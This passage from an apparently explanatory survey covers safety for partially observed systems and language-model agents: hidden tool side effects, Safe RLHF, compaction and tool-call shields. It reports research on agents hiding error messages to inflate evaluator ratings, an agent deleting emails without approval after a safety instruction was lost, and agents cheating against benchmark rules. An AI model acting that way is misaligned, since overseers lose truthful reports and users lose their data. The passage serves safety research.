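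Cao and Bansal also compared it with an adaptive method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). Cao and Bansal's implementation of that method checks the learned safety value against its own later estimates. These were consistent with each other even though the world model was wrong, so the method didn't prevent the crash.

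Cao and Bansal tested their filter in 480 replays of recorded throws on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. It has no formal safety guarantee, and it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. It also compares one latent state with another, so it can't detect a variable missing from both. For the cart and pole, the observed error would stay at zero even after the cart left the track.

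## Do these results carry over to language-model agents?

These results carry over only in part. A language-model agent acts through software tools, for example to edit files, update a company's records or send email. A POMDP describes the agent's situation well, but nobody has a complete transition model of the systems it acts on, and harm is hard to express as a cost function.

### The state behind the tool outputs

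*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such a POMDP. The hidden state is the entire database of a simulated company, an action is a tool call with its parameters, and the observation is the tool's response. More than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows change other records in the background.

In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose clearance level is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, so a workflow lowers their clearance by one level. The second assignment then breaks the clearance rule, but the agent sees only two success messages.

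Gupta and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 50 tasks. When the models saw only tool responses, they completed 22% to 38% of the tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When they also saw a log of every database change, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking a constraint. Hidden state is only part of the problem, because even with the log, the best model completed 58% of the tasks and broke a constraint in about half of those.

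Other papers define the state differently. *CoVe* (2026) includes the user's unstated intent. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses the conversation history in place of a belief. The full history loses no evidence, but the model still has to work out what that evidence implies. In practice, the agent may not have the full history. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) assumes that the agent can access only a bounded window.

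### A cost limit on text

The best-known use of a cost limit in language-model training is older than most of this work on agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn a high predicted reward. Dai and colleagues added a limit on harm in 2023 and called the method Safe RLHF. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, it learns a reward r(x, y) for how helpful response y is to prompt x, and a separate cost c(x, y) for how harmful it is. Training then solves

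maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

with a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The cost model takes only the prompt and the response as input. That may be enough to recognise an insult, but not to judge a command that deletes a folder, which could be a spare copy or the only one. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) defines the state as the text, including the dialogue and any retrieved documents. This makes the state fully observable, but it excludes the files or accounts that the text affects.

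The limit also applies to an average over prompts, so harmless responses to most prompts can offset very harmful responses to a few. Several successors address this or simplify training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. None of these methods gives the cost model access to the state behind the text.

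A limit is easier to enforce when the agent can observe the cost. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a hard limit on what an agent spends on tool calls, each of which has a listed price.

### When the people scoring the agent can't see the state

Learned rewards and costs depend on what the human evaluators could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that sees the state while the person comparing its runs sees only observations. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the person sees no error, the assistant may not have tried to install anything, or it may have hidden the error from a failed installation.

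Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, leaving the computer alone 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows every success. The person thinks there is a 10% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure, and so values a blank log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as the person sees it |
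|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this person's choices favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. It stops favouring hiding only if the person thinks that more than five in six blank logs hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for observations that depend deterministically on the state. Let G be the true return of a run and G_obs its return as the person sees it. The difference is the overestimate E⁺ minus the underestimate E⁻:

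G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the optimal policy but has a lower true return. Its average E⁺ − E⁻ must then be higher, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, such as when the agent hides errors. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true return to make a good impression, for instance by logging unnecessary detail in its output.

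Giving the training algorithm information about what the person believes may not solve the problem. In the example, the algorithm could calculate that 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure plus 0.9 times the value of an untouched computer equals −0.6. The true values of −6 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 3 and −1, which would make hiding errors the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in some problems but can lead to arbitrarily large losses in others.

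The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a simple model of human choice. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, one by Denison and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of what happened or had little time. A cost model trained on blank logs would have the same weakness, so an agent could meet its cost limit by hiding failures.

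### Instructions lost from the context

In a constrained POMDP, the limit is part of the problem definition, so the agent can't lose it. A language-model agent often has its limit only as a sentence in its context window, the text it can read at one time. When the window fills up, the surrounding software replaces the earlier text with a summary (a step called compaction), and the summary may omit the limit.

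In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had lost a safety instruction. Yue had told the agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, to suggest emails to delete but not to act without approval. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the instruction had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Simon Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. According to Goldman, the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

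*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the case into an experiment with 100 sessions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message that told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping the instruction in the context reduces deletions but doesn't eliminate them.

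In a broader test, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues then had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions, which the software added to each summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses with stronger models. Its programming task had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows had almost the same task scores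 when they compacted more often, so a developer who tracked only scores would miss the loss. The loss doesn't explain why agents started to cheat, though, because cheating began before the first compaction.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The finite-window bounds for POMDPs don't cover this case because they assume that old information stops mattering.

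### Checking each tool call

A rule can also be enforced outside the model's context. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a company's written policy into code that checks every proposed tool call and can allow it, block it or request more information first. The policy concerns the hidden database, but the code relies on a ledger of facts taken from tool responses, so an unnoticed side effect can make a forbidden call look acceptable.

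They therefore added a component that guesses hidden rules from past runs and tests them in a fresh copy of the system. The table shows the share of 20 *World of Workflows* tasks that agents completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | No check | Check only | Check and learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
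| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

The check alone raised the share of runs that obeyed the policy from 55–75% to 85–100%, but it barely changed safe completion for three of the four models. Removing the learned rules from the full GLM system cut safe completion from 75% to 40%, while removing the check cut it only to 70%, a difference of one task. Knowing about hidden effects therefore seems to have mattered more than enforcing the policy. Learning about those effects requires a copy of the system in which mistakes do no harm.

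Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none, with no significant change in task success when the guard explained its refusals. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a second language model to turn free text into the facts that its checker needs. The checker applies its rules exactly, but the facts it receives may be wrong.

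*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adapted latent safety filters from robotics to language-model agents, training them for simulated driving, shopping and assistant tasks. These filters need a simulator that reliably reports harm, and they can't distinguish situations that share a latent state.

### A proved bound on irreversible harm

Most of the guarantees for POMDPs apply to language-model agents only by analogy. A recursive budget requires an expected cost for every tool call. An exact shield requires a list of possible transitions, and nobody has such a list for the internet or a large company's software. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study that dealt with the probability of a violation. That study, *ProbGuard* (2025), learns a Markov chain of an agent's behaviour and intervenes before predicted violations. It was tested on embodied agents and autonomous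 driving.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, have since proved a bound for tool-using agents. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and their values form the state. Logs of past runs give a set of plausible transition probabilities P for each state and tool call. The highest possible probability of irreversible harm within k calls is then

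V_k(s) = max over allowed a and plausible P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

where V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. The shield forbids calls until this probability is within a chosen limit. The logs don't have to contain accidents, because a call that never appears in them counts as maximally uncertain. The bound holds with a chosen confidence for any agent behind the shield, so an owner can replace the language model without recalculating it.

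One experiment tested a scripted agent and six language-model controllers with up to 7 billion parameters in a simulated file system, with a 5% limit over ten calls. Without the shield, the agents caused harm in up to 85% of runs, depending on the controller. They caused no harm in 1,050 runs with the shield. One model's success rate rose from 3% to 39% with the shield because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Another version of the shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified that the risk was zero, but an adversarial controller still caused harm every time.

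The proof assumes that the chosen facts have the Markov property and that the engineer has listed every possible result of each call. In the equipment example, a shield whose facts omitted the fall in clearance could allow the second assignment. Baheri and Wei also prove a version that permits some dependence on the rest of the history. If that history can change the next-state probabilities by at most η in total, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T calls. With ten calls, an η of 0.01 can add five percentage points, which is the whole 5% limit.

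Testing the logs can reveal some missing facts. When Baheri and Wei removed confirmation from the set of facts, their test found a dependence on the previous state in 4 of the 7 state-action pairs it could check. But passing the test doesn't show that a set of facts is adequate. The test also looks back only one step, so it can miss a side effect that depends on something the agent did much earlier.
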